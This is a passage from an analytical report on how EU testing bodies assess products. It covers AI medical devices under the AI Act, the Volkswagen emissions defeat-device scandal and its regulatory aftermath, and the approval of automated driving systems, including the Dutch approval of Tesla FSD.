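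AI devices made up only about 4% of the members' new device certificates and about 2% of new applications. The 175 certificates may cover fewer than 175 devices, since the survey counts certificates for quality systems as well as for products. Team-NB says manufacturers are holding back applications until the EU finishes revising device law. But AI applications fell more steeply than applications in general, and uncertainty about the AI Act may be part of the reason.

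Spread evenly across the 41 members in the survey, 86 applications come to about two a year each. At that rate, a trainee assigned all of a member's AI files would need two and a half years to complete the five full assessments that EU guidance suggests for reviewers trained in-house. The files may also differ from one another. Assessing a program that detects pneumonia on images teaches a reviewer little about software that predicts heart failure from blood results.

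Experience is easier to keep than to gain, because a notified body continues to audit the manufacturers it has certified and to review significant changes to their devices, and AI developers change their products often. If certificates grew by 40% to reach 175, members issued about 125 in 2024, which leaves roughly 300 certificates from the two years to follow up. This gives experienced reviewers a reasonable amount of work, but most of it doesn't count as a full assessment for a trainee.

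The other way to get expertise is to hire people who already understand machine learning and teach them about devices. RAPS's *Euro Convergence* (2025), a conference report from a society of regulatory professionals, describes two large bodies doing this. BSI, a British certification group, has been recruiting AI experts as technical reviewers since March 2021 and building its ability to audit algorithms. TÜV SÜD, a German one, hires software and AI specialists and trains them in medical devices. Sarah Mathew of BSI said that data scientists are "very expensive" and that notified bodies have to compete with other companies for them.

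Device law limits how quickly a testing body can make full use of AI specialists hired from other industries. A machine-learning engineer who has spent ten years at a bank lacks the required experience with healthcare products, so she normally can't sign a review. She can examine the data and the tests while a qualified colleague takes responsibility for the whole file. The body therefore needs both people on each file for a few years.

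Joint training helps a little. Team-NB's academy helps notified bodies train their auditors through courses on 12 topics in the two device regulations. The courses use presentations and case studies, partly to help reviewers from different bodies judge similar files in similar ways. Team-NB also holds regular sessions on clinical evidence, where senior experts compare the hardest questions and take the answers back to their colleagues. The case studies seem the most useful part for AI. If a body with forty AI files shared one in which everybody had been misled by the test data, reviewers from a body with two files would learn about the problem years before they met it themselves. But the files are confidential and the bodies compete for clients, which limits what they can share. A case study also doesn't count as one of the five full assessments.

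### What the AI Act asks of notified bodies

Article 31 of the AI Act sets the requirements for notified bodies, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. A notified body must be independent of the developer it assesses, of the developer's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI, or do consultancy that would compromise their judgement. It must have suitable cybersecurity, procedures to protect confidential information and, in most cases, liability insurance.

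The article's staffing requirements are much shorter than those in device law, and they don't specify degrees, years of experience or rules for each role. The body must always have enough people with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, of data and data computing, and of the Act's requirements. If it uses outside experts, it must know enough itself to evaluate their work.

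The Act is more specific about access. The body can have full access, including remote access, to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for its work. It can ask the developer for more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests itself. It can see the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request and after exhausting all other reasonable means. If the training data fail the requirements, the developer must retrain the system before applying again.

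These rights are strong, but they only help a body that has the means to use them. To test the pneumonia program independently, a body would need computing power, someone who can write the test, and labelled X-rays that the developer has never used. Without its own images, it could only rerun the developer's test on the developer's data, which would not expose the scanner problem.

The amendments also added a list of codes that define each body's scope under the Act. One set covers the relevant product law and another the type of AI. The pneumonia program would fall under AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video. If the developer added a general-purpose language model to draft the radiologist's report, the body would also need AIH 0301, which covers all generative AI. "Agentic AI", or systems that carry out tasks with some independence, shares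 AIH 0401 with every emerging technology that has no code of its own, so a body could earn that code with one kind of system and then receive a file about a very different one. The Commission can add or move codes, but the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six.

### Designation and the new dates

Medical device bodies applying for designation under the AI Act can reuse documents from their existing designation, and a body designated under several product laws has to apply only once. Where the product law provides for it, they can also make a single application and go through one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. Team-NB had supported coordination between member states in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) because time was short.

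| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act can be limited |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for the uses listed in the Act itself, such as certain biometric systems |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
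| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in medical devices, a year later than the original date |

In the meantime, a device body may assess AI against the Act's requirements if the authorities have already checked its independence and competence as part of its existing designation. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article gives only the deadline for applying. If the recital is right, the power ends about six months before the rules for devices begin.

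A body that applies on the last day has only about six months to get its designation before August 2028. If certification still takes 13 to 18 months, a manufacturer that waits for its usual body to be designated and applies that August may well not get its certificate until late 2029.

A type and model lawfully on the market before 2 August 2028 can stay on sale without the AI Act assessment until its design changes significantly. This eases some of the pressure, but it also gives the developer of the pneumonia program a reason not to retrain it for older patients, if retraining would count as a significant change.

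No notified body for medical devices seems to be designated under the AI Act yet. After negotiators agreed the amendments in May 2026, Team-NB wrote that designation could start only once the EU and its member states had adopted the necessary implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. It complained that legislators had left almost two years largely unused.

DEKRA, a German testing company, announced in March 2026 that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for biometric AI systems under the Act, and BSI says it holds accreditation for the same field. Accredited bodies still need to be designated, and experience with face recognition would not qualify them to assess software that detects pneumonia.

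### Is there a shortage, and how strict should the rules be?

In October 2025 Team-NB warned the Commission that a lack of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the AI Act. It said long waits would keep new AI products off the market, and an uneven spread of bodies would widen differences between countries. In its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025), Team-NB also objected to staff requirements that become "unnecessarily detailed", because keeping specialists qualified is expensive. It asked the EU to rely on existing designations and to consider ways to compensate bodies for extra work caused by incomplete files, repeated tests and manufacturers' delays.

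Some evidence supports the warning. At the 2025 conference, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, which makes medical equipment, noted that only 20 of Team-NB's 44 members were interested in designation under the AI Act, and he expected the field to consolidate. A manufacturer whose testing body does not seek designation would have to move its AI devices to another one.

Seven months after the warning, however, Team-NB reported that its members had more assessors than they needed and had laid some off. The warning and the report can both be true, since having extra catheter reviewers doesn't give a testing body anyone who can review training data. But the surplus weakens the argument that the bodies lack capacity in general. They lack AI specialists, and perhaps a good enough reason to pay for them while applications are falling.

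The complaint about detail is harder to assess because the letter doesn't name a requirement that Team-NB would drop. Team-NB is presumably worried about what national authorities will add when they apply Article 31, since the article itself says less about staff than device law does.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), by staff of the German Accreditation Body, argues for stricter treatment because relying on each sector's existing procedures may leave gaps in which bodies assess AI and in the requirements those bodies must meet. An accreditor has an interest in more accreditation, but the figures support part of this concern. Of the 52 bodies designated under the device regulation by the end of 2025, 42 had been designated by the end of 2023, before the AI Act entered into force. The authorities that designated those 42 had no reason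 to ask about "data and data computing" in the Act's sense. Their assessments can reasonably show that a body is independent and keeps its records in order, but they are weak evidence that its staff would ask, for example, how many patients over 75 were in the test data.

Team-NB has a good case for reusing most of the existing paperwork, but a poor one if it also means reusing the competence check. Under the amended Act, evidence from an existing designation can cover both the paperwork and the competence check during the interim period.

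The rules may also change again. Parliament's health committee has backed most of the Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform device law (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies that sell independent checks, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients. The reform is not settled, so a body deciding today whether to hire a data scientist doesn't know which AI requirements she will be checking in 2028.

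## Cars: the Volkswagen diesel case

Unlike the PIP auditors, who missed a warning in the company's purchase records, the engineers who tested Volkswagen's diesel cars had no such warning in their results, because the cars were clean during the official test. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the airways. Software in the engine's computer detected when a test was under way and ran the pollution controls fully, then cut them back for ordinary driving. *Cheating of vehicle emissions* (Juul, 2016), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million cars worldwide.

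### How Europe approved a diesel car

Before a new car model can go on sale in the EU, a national authority must certify that it meets the rules. This certification is called type approval, and one country's approval is valid in all the others. In 2015 a manufacturer could apply to any of 28 national authorities. Testing bodies designated by these authorities, called technical services, carried out or supervised the tests.

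A European Parliament committee of inquiry spent a year examining this system, and Gieseke and Gerbrandy (2017) set out its findings in *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*. The manufacturer usually chose and paid the technical service. The car then ran on rollers in a laboratory through the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds last updated in 1997. The test began with a cold engine in a room between 20 and 30 °C, repeated a slow urban pattern four times and finished with a faster stretch, all in about 20 minutes. The limit for a diesel car was 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under Euro 6, which applied to new types from 2014. If the car passed, the national authority signed the certificate.

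The laboratory often belonged to the manufacturer, and the technical service only supervised the tests. Authorities could object to the manufacturer's choice of technical service but seldom did. They hardly ever refused an approval, because a manufacturer that expected a refusal would stop the process. Manufacturers could also choose among authorities, which differed in their fees, their speed and how strictly they read the rules. Some authorities asked only for a written declaration that no other country had already rejected the car.

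### Why the test could not expose the software

A diesel engine that burns fuel efficiently tends to produce more NOx, so the car needs equipment to reduce it. One system feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, another traps NOx in a catalyst, and a third injects urea from a tank. Each has drawbacks, such as the extra fuel the trap uses when it cleans itself, or the more frequent refills the owner has to make when the car injects more urea. The manufacturer chooses the settings that the engine's computer uses to control how heavily the car relies on each system.

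EU law banned defeat devices, which are design elements that sense conditions such as temperature, vehicle speed or engine speed and use those readings to weaken the pollution controls in normal driving. The law allowed a few exceptions, including one for protecting the engine from damage.

The driving cycle made a test easy to recognise. Its speeds, duration and starting temperature were public, and hardly any real journey matches all of them. A program that compares the car's sensor readings with this known pattern can therefore tell a test from ordinary driving.

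Gieseke and Gerbrandy concluded that the test cycle by definition could not detect a defeat device. A technical service that calibrated its instruments perfectly, followed the cycle exactly and repeated the test ten times would still have recorded ten clean results. Proficiency testing wouldn't have helped, since ten laboratories measuring the same Volkswagen would have agreed with one another. An accreditor observing the test would have seen competent work.

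Authorities had no access to the source code of engine computers. The experts who advised the inquiry agreed that even with unrestricted access, searching the software for a defeat device wasn't workable because the software is so complex.

### Three cars on the road in California

The discovery came from outside the approval system. In November 2012 representatives of Horiba, a maker of measuring equipment, contacted engineers at West Virginia University about a project for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that wanted to know how much NOx European diesel cars sold in the United States emitted in actual use. According to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on the project, the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000.

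The engineers chose three cars certified to the US limit of about 44 milligrams per kilometre, which was much stricter than Europe's. They checked each car for fault codes and fitted it with portable instruments that measure the exhaust while the car is moving. Then they drove it over five routes in California, including a motorway into Los Angeles, city streets in San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. California's air regulator also ran two of the cars through the official US test cycle in its certification laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*.

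| Car | NOx system | Official cycle, on rollers | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap | 22 mg/km, half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea | 16 mg/km, about a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route |

On the road, car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx as it had on the rollers. Cold starts couldn't explain the gap, because a cold engine normally emits more NOx and the road drives started with the engine warm. Car B also covered nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, averaging six times the limit. But it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so a road test confined to a level motorway might have missed the excess emissions.

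Thompson and colleagues suggested a technical cause for part of car A's excess emissions, warned that three cars were too few to support general conclusions, and accused nobody of cheating. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015), a university announcement from September 2015, identified the two worst performers as Volkswagens.

It took a regulator with the power to demand an explanation to find out why the cars did so badly. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen to justify how its cars controlled emissions, and according to the inquiry, this led to the company's admission. The EPA was suspicious partly because the cars emitted more on the test cycle after a warm start than after a cold one, the reverse of what an engineer would expect. It issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September 2015. Thiruvengadam (2019),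 a member of the university team, gave serendipity a major role in the story and wrote that California's regulator "carried the torch".

US regulators also retested about 15% of vehicles themselves, according to ICCT (2015), while the EU had no such tests. This difference probably mattered less than it seems to, because the Volkswagens passed in California's laboratory too. Repeating the same test can catch a manufacturer that misreported its results, but not a car programmed to detect the test.

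### What the European authorities knew

Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that the European Commission and the national authorities had known since at least 2004 or 2005 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission's own Joint Research Centre published road measurements in early 2011 that showed average emissions of two to four times the limit, and up to 14 times in some parts of a drive. ICCT (2014) then gathered data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering more than 6,400 km. All but one of the parties that supplied its European data belonged to the Commission's working group on road testing.

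Nearly everyone blamed the excess emissions on the outdated test cycle and on manufacturers that tuned their cars to pass it. This explanation was sensible and largely correct, since the excess affected most diesel cars and not just Volkswagens. But it also made it easy to stop looking for other causes, even though US regulators had found defeat devices in cars in 1995 and in heavy vehicles in 1998. In April 2012 the Joint Research Centre reported by email that one diesel car met its limits only between 20 and 30 °C, and a Commission official called this "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". Two senior officials in the same department later said that nobody had told them.

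Before September 2015, authorities and technical services ran only the prescribed test cycle when approving cars. The inquiry criticised authorities for relying on tests in manufacturers' laboratories when they should have had the staff and money to test cars themselves. It also found that authorities rarely audited technical services. Some of these services sold manufacturers advice on obtaining approval, and the inquiry said that failing to investigate this was maladministration. It did not apply that term to the fees manufacturers paid for testing, because EU rules provided for them. The authorities and technical services denied that such payments affected their independence.

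Their main defence was that the law required only the test cycle. The 2007 emissions regulation said that cars had to comply "in normal use", but it didn't define normal use, and there was no official method for checking compliance in normal use or for finding a defeat device. The inquiry also heard that a technical service that voluntarily added tests would bear the cost and might lose customers. This is a fair point about technical services, because one that failed a car on a test it had invented would have had no agreed method to support the result.

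It is a weaker defence for the authorities, which had to enforce the ban on defeat devices. Nothing in the law stopped them from running other tests, and no member state had asked the Commission to clarify the ban. At a hearing in October 2016 the German authority said it had seen no clear sign of defeat devices and therefore no need for further testing. *National Technical Services and Type-approval Authorities* (2016), by the Greens/EFA group in the Parliament, objected that the authority couldn't have obtained clearer signs without further testing. The Greens were hardly neutral, but the objection is sound. TÜV Rheinland's duty to investigate PIP had the same weakness. The Commission had made a similar excuse, and Gieseke and Gerbrandy replied that "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought".

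After the scandal broke, authorities in seven countries ran tests beyond the standard cycle. The Dutch authority investigated 30 vehicles, found unusual behaviour in 16 and asked the manufacturers to explain it. In France, only 4 of 52 vehicles met their emissions limit when tested outside the laboratory.

### Running a test and questioning it

The technical services were competent by the definition in NIST's handbook, because they could carry out a specified test and produce accurate data. The case shows that such competence guarantees little when a product can behave differently during the test. Somebody also had to ask whether a car that did well on the test cycle was clean on the road.

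To catch a car that passes an emissions test without being clean, an engineer has to understand why the test is designed the way it is and how a car might cheat it. She then has to think of a change that shouldn't affect emissions much, such as a warm start, a cooler room or a real road, and know how big a difference would be suspicious. A university team with three cars, modest funding and no access to the source code could do most of this.

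Judging the manufacturers' explanations was harder, because officials who didn't know when an engine needed protection would have had to take the company's word for it. When European authorities found odd results after 2015, manufacturers usually replied that they had to protect the engine, and in most cases the authorities didn't find that they had broken the law. Some of these replies deserved more doubt. Experts told the inquiry that once the exhaust is hot enough, there is no plausible technical reason to switch off a NOx trap or a urea system because of the outside temperature. Recirculating exhaust in very cold weather does risk clogging parts of the engine, but the experts thought that manufacturers could quickly get it working down to about 0 °C. Some manufacturers were switching off pollution controls below 17 °C.

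Specialists could also disagree. The German authority alleged that certain Fiat Chrysler vehicles contained a prohibited device, the Italian authority that had approved them disagreed, and the dispute went to mediation. Even a technical service that knew which variation to try would have needed someone to ask for the extra test, pay for it and accept the result.

The FCC requires radio certifiers to recognise when a test procedure needs interpreting, which comes close to requiring that they can question a test. Accreditors could check for this ability directly by asking a laboratory's engineers how they would cheat their own test and what they would do if they suspected a client of cheating.

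### What Regulation 2018/858 changed

The EU rewrote its approval system in *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which has applied since 1 September 2020.

Under European Union rules for technical services, either the national authority or the national accreditation body assesses each applicant and visits its premises. An authority that does the assessment itself must bring in a joint team with representatives of at least two other member states and the Commission, and other countries can then question the report. An accreditation body does not need a joint team. A designation lasts five years, with an on-site check at least every 30 months, and the authority may watch the technical service at work at any time. The Commission can investigate doubts about a technical service's competence, and can suspend or withdraw its designation if the member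 state fails to act.

Staff must have appropriate skills, technical knowledge, training and experience, but the articles on competence set no minimum number of years, unlike device law, which sets one for its reviewers. If an authority assesses technical services itself, two other authorities evaluate it at least every five years.

These are reasonable checks on whether a technical service runs tests properly, but improper testing was not the problem in 2015. A joint team visiting a technical service that tested Volkswagens would most likely have watched an engineer run the cycle correctly. Technical services may also still supervise tests in a manufacturer's laboratory. The Commission had proposed that manufacturers no longer pay technical services directly, but that proposal was dropped during the negotiations, according to EUbusiness' *Dieselgate* (2017).

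Other parts of the regulation give more people the means to question an approval. Each year, every member state must test cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before and a minimum of five. A country with 3 million registrations must do at least 75 tests. If a country does more than five, a fifth of its required minimum must be emissions tests, or 15 in this example. A country with 200,000 registrations or fewer can stop at five and has no quota for emissions tests. These numbers are small, though the West Virginia team needed only three cars.

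The Commission must run its own tests at its own expense, and if it hires a technical service, it can't use the one that did the original approval test. It also visits each approval authority, normally once every five years, to assess its procedures using a random sample of approvals. A visit normally lasts no more than two days and never more than three, which is enough to look at procedures but leaves little time to rework a difficult approval.

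The new penalties were needed. *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), a European Parliament summary of the inquiry, noted that member states had neither penalised a manufacturer over the affair nor withdrawn any approval. The Commission can now fine manufacturers and technical services up to €30,000 per non-compliant car and start EU-wide recalls.

Manufacturers must also give qualified third parties the data they need for testing, including the settings used in the approval test, and national authorities have to take published results from recognised testers into account. A team like West Virginia's would now have a legal route to both the data and the authorities. The inquiry committee had backed a new EU agency to oversee approvals, as the campaign group Transport & Environment reported in *Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing regulator*,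 but lawmakers settled for a forum of national authorities that the Commission chairs.

The authorities that check cars on the market can now demand access to software and algorithms. The experts' doubts about searching code apply here too, so access probably helps most when an official already suspects something and knows where to look. Since 2016 manufacturers have also had to disclose the strategies their cars use to alter emission controls in particular conditions, which may prove more useful. Officials then have a list to ask about, and a false declaration is itself an offence, however well the manufacturer has hidden the code.

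Since September 2017 new types of car have also had to pass a test on the road with portable emissions-measuring equipment. The initial rules let a diesel car emit 2.1 times the Euro 6 limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, which the inquiry considered technically unjustified. Software could still try to detect a road test, for example by sensing a change in exhaust pressure or an open boot. The Commission's 2017 guidance therefore suggests that authorities vary the standard test conditions unpredictably. The Parliament's *Recommendation following the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* asks for road tests over a wide range of temperatures, speeds and altitudes.

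### The record up to 2026

There is little evidence of how well the regulation works. Under its *Article 90* (2020), member states had until 1 September 2025 to tell the Commission how they had applied the new procedures, and the Commission had to use their reports to evaluate the regulation a year later. In May 2026 Teffer (2026), a journalist at the Dutch outlet Follow the Money, requested the reports under EU access rules. The Commission sent him documents including reports from Finland and Latvia, and he noted that only three member states had reported.

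The missing reports don't prove that the other countries neglected their checks, because they also have to report on market surveillance through other channels. But the regulation was introduced partly because governments failed to enforce car law or to tell Brussels what they were doing, and most governments appear to have missed this deadline too. The Commission's evaluation, due on 1 September 2026, doesn't seem to be public yet. Three reports would give it little evidence to rely on, particularly if they came mostly from small countries that carry out few tests.

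The most telling evidence would be how often tests of cars on the road have contradicted an approval, and whether anyone then asked the technical service why it had noticed nothing. The rules may change before anyone has collected this evidence. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation was due, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) included amendments to Regulation 2018/858.

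## Cars: approving automated driving

Volkswagen's software could recognise the official emissions test because the test used the same speeds every time. Automated cars are harder to test, since any fixed set of manoeuvres covers only a small part of what they will meet on the road. European regulators have therefore shifted much of the assessment from track tests to the developer's own evidence, so testing bodies now need to know how to judge that evidence.

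The rules treat driver assistance systems and automated driving systems differently. With driver assistance, the driver watches the road and stays responsible. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as a certain route or speed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the Netherlands approved in April 2026, is a driver assistance system despite its name.

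### Why a track test isn't enough

On a test track, an engineer can check that a car brakes for a dummy pedestrian that moves out from behind a van. This test is useful, but the engineer learns little from it about how the car would respond to a pedestrian carrying a mattress, or to a cyclist riding the wrong way through roadworks in the rain. A developer who knows the test manoeuvres in advance can also tune the car to them, even without meaning to cheat.

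Driving on public roads helps less than one might expect, because serious crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every $m$ kilometres. If a system is exactly that safe, the chance that it drives $n$ kilometres without a fatal crash is about $e^{-n/m}$. To show with 95% confidence that the system is at least as safe as human drivers, the chance of a clean record by luck has to fall to 5%:

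$$e^{-n/m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 3m$$

If $m$ is 200 million kilometres, the system would need to drive 600 million kilometres without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars, each driving 500 km a day, would take almost 33 years to cover that distance. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rate can be tested sooner, but the result applies only to those crashes.

A software update may make a car drive better on average but worse at one kind of junction, so the tester can't assume that kilometres driven by the old version still count as evidence for the new one.

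### Four sets of rules

Countries write most vehicle rules together at a United Nations forum in Geneva, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. The EU applies many of these rules and adds its own.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars that keep their lane on motorways and similar roads without supervision, with a driver who must take over on request | In force since 2021 |
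| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Driverless vehicles in a set area or on a set route, and automated parking | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems in general, for countries that use type approval | Adopted by the forum in June 2026, not yet in force |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | The same subject, for countries with other legal systems, including the United States | Adopted in June 2026; each country decides whether to put it into its own law |

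UN Regulation 157 originally limited speeds to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The EU regulation initially limited how many vehicles a manufacturer could get approved. The March 2026 amendment removed the limits on vehicle numbers for automated parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

UN Regulation 185 is the broadest of the four. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. But the rules set no numerical threshold for this. According to a meeting report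 on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation documents, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on monitoring in use and the developer's safety management and safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is free from unreasonable risk. It suits technology that changes quickly, because the developer can argue from whatever evidence fits its design. However, assessing a safety case takes much more expertise than measuring whether a car stopped within 30 metres, because the assessor has to think of what the developer left out.

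### How an assessment works

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives the procedure in detail, and this account follows its original text. Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital.

The approval authority first audits the company's safety management system, the processes, training and tools it uses to keep the shuttle safe from design to scrapping. The company must show that it tracks failures, controls its suppliers, and audits its own processes regularly, for instance every two years. A company that passes gets a certificate valid for up to three years.

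The company then supplies its documents in three parts. A short information document describes the system. A longer package covers the conditions in which the shuttle may drive, such as its maximum speed and the weather, as well as its sensors, outline software architecture and response to failures. The company must explain how every input affects the shuttle's behaviour. The third part, the hazard analysis, contains the company's trade secrets and stays on its premises, where the authority can inspect it. The company must keep this analysis for ten years after production ends.

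The authority spot-checks the company's safety argument rather than reworking all of it. It looks at whether the reasoning is logical and whether the company has built it into the shuttle's functions. It also checks whether the company's validation covers a reasonable range of situations. For example, an assessor might notice that ambulances reverse out of a bay beside the hospital stop, but that no scenario in the file includes a reversing ambulance.

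Simulation can cover situations that are difficult to stage, such as a child running out between two buses. The company must show that its simulator is valid by comparing simulated results with those of physical tests, which simulation can't replace.

The next tests take place on a track and on the road. The authority chooses the functions to test, and a technical service performs or witnesses the tests. Testers feed false signals into the electronics to imitate a broken component and see whether the shuttle stops safely. They also observe the shuttle in real traffic. The authority can add scenarios that aren't in the regulation. European authorities could also do this when they approved diesel cars, but they rarely did.

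After approval, the company must keep collecting data and report relevant safety incidents to the authorities. Researchers are also looking for warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt. In an October 2026 presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission described tests of such indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Near misses happen far more often than deaths, so an authority could learn from them within months.

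### What the assessors have to know

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for the car and for its assessors, who must have the necessary technical and administrative knowledge. They must be competent to assess against ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, which covers hazards from faults such as a failed sensor. They must also know ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a working camera mistaking the white side of a lorry for the sky, and be able to relate both standards to the car's cybersecurity. Assessors should demonstrate this competence through qualifications or training records.

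These criteria are more specific than those in Regulation 2018/858, but they don't require a minimum number of years of experience with the technology either. They also barely cover machine learning, so an assessor could meet all of them without ever having examined a neural network's training data.

This gap is growing because some developers now use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera images to steering, a design known as end-to-end. Older systems have separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path, and an assessor can examine each one. The EU regulation requires developers of driverless vehicles to explain how each input affects the car's behaviour, which they may not be able to do for an end-to-end system. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan noted that such models offer limited insight into their decisions, that their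 behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues first and amending the rules later.

The Netherlands has proposed another approach, also listed there, in which authorities would assess how a developer manages its data, models, testing and changes. They would then not need AI tests for particular products or a new approval for each model update. This would save a lot of scarce expertise, but checks on procedures can miss faulty products. TÜV Rheinland was checking PIP's procedures while the company was filling implants with the wrong gel. An audit of AI management would therefore need to be combined with some direct tests of the car.

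British officials found requirements in UN Regulation 185 with no matching instructions for assessing them, and instructions with no matching requirement. A workshop on applying the new rules, which first met on 15 October 2026, may help assessors agree on how to handle such gaps. Its secretaries come from the TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, and OICA, the carmakers' international association. Both organisations know the practical problems and have an interest in how they are resolved.

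### The Dutch assessment of Tesla

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components. On 10 April 2026 it approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, for use in the Netherlands. The system takes over many driving tasks. The driver may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to steer. Sensors monitor the driver's eyes and hands. According to RDW, a driver who keeps looking away gets warnings and eventually can't use the system for a while.

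FSD doesn't fully comply with UN Regulation 171, the rule for driver assistance systems, so RDW used Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858. This article lets an authority provisionally approve new technology that conflicts with existing requirements, if the manufacturer shows that the technology is at least as safe.

RDW assessed the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, reports more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours. RDW did these runs with its own equipment on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe. Most of this data must have come from Tesla's test vehicles, since RDW's testers would have had to average 600 km/h to cover that distance in 3,000 hours.

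So RDW had to decide how far to trust the company's figures. It checked how Tesla had collected the data and whether they were complete and accurate, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. The analysis compared test vehicles using FSD with recent Tesla models without it. This was sensible, because comparing them with all cars would have credited FSD with the benefits of newer brakes and bodywork. But people who drive test vehicles may be more attentive than ordinary owners, and RDW's explanation doesn't describe any correction for this or give the results of the comparison.

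RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands since the approval, without any "relevant incidents". By the calculation above, that distance without an event rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than one event every 8 million kilometres. This is useful evidence about ordinary crashes, if RDW counts them as relevant, but far too little to assess the risk of fatal ones. The record also reflects the combined performance of the system and an alert driver. RDW has asked Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly so that the regulator notices problems sooner.

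RDW's conclusion changed slightly. At first it said that strict driver monitoring made FSD safer than other driver assistance systems. In June it said that FSD was at least as safe as the others, which is all that Article 39 requires.

### Criticism of the evidence

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that the company had published itself. Ten of the 11 traffic safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised the figures (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). According to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026), they saw the figures as misleading marketing. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval.

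RDW answered that it had not relied on the manufacturer's information alone. The figures could well have been in Tesla's file without deciding the outcome. RDW spent 18 months on the file and ran 1,000 tests, so it did far more than the authorities that approved diesel cars based on one test cycle. But outsiders can't confirm how much the figures influenced the decision, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval and RDW can publish only part of what it saw.

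The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, had already asked RDW for the evidence in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter sent six days after the approval. ETSC wrote that available research had found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond those that compulsory features such as automatic emergency braking already prevent. It asked whether RDW had tested FSD in other EU countries and at night, how it had assessed drivers who come to rely on the system too much, and whether it knew of two American investigations into FSD. RDW's June explanation covers weather and road types but doesn't mention darkness or the investigations. RDW has said that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, which is a reason to be cautious about American crash figures. But an investigation into how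 the system copes with glare would still be a reason to test that.

### How other countries judged it

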